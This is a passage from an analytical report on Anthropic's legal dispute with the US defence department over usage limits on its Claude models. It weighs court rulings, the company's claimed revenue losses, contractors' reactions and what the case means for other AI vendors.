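Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate of its losses, and Lin's rulings blocked the measures that would have done the most damage. The remaining loss is probably well below the company's figure. Even a loss of $1 billion a year would be about 1.5% of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

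Some contractors may still go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with 50 projects, five of them for the military, might find it simpler to stop entirely than to prove that nobody used Claude on those five.

Anthropic warned investors about such reactions in its October filing. According to Nolan, the company said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protection. A customer might ask, for example, for the right to leave without penalty if the government bans Claude again. Anthropic also said in the filing that it could get worse treatment in government contracts because of its political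 positions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

Anthropic also gained some customers. The defence agreement could have paid at most $100 million a year on average, and about 417,000 new subscribers at $20 a month would replace that. Nobody knows how many of the consumers who switched in early March became paying subscribers, and businesses were already moving to Claude before the ban.

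The government argued that Anthropic's growth between April and June showed the label had not hurt the company's reputation. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after the court had suspended most of the measures. For the same reason, the growth is poor evidence that resisting the Pentagon helped Anthropic's business.

### How far the case generalises

The department required security approvals and tested models before use, so it did not reject safety in general. It objected to a vendor limiting what it could do with the models. The same administration had signed the July 2025 agreement while both limits were in force, so its position changed within months.

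Other parts of the government still wanted Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff in March that it would disable the model, but by October it was planning to award Anthropic a contract without competition. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports in April. These agencies may have wanted the most capable model, whatever they thought of Anthropic's limits.

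The lesson of the case also depends on which court was right about the motive. If Lin was right, the administration was punishing a critic, and a quieter company with the same limits might only have lost the contract. If the appeals panel was right, any vendor that insisted on such limits could face exclusion. Anthropic is also unusual in campaigning for AI regulation, so it is hard to separate the reaction to its contract from the reaction to its politics. Other governments may behave differently. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe.

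The case may still discourage rivals from insisting on usage limits. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Suppose a vendor earns $2 billion a year from federal agencies and their contractors, and thinks insisting on a limit carries a 5% chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the vendor might drop the limit even if it thought the use was dangerous.
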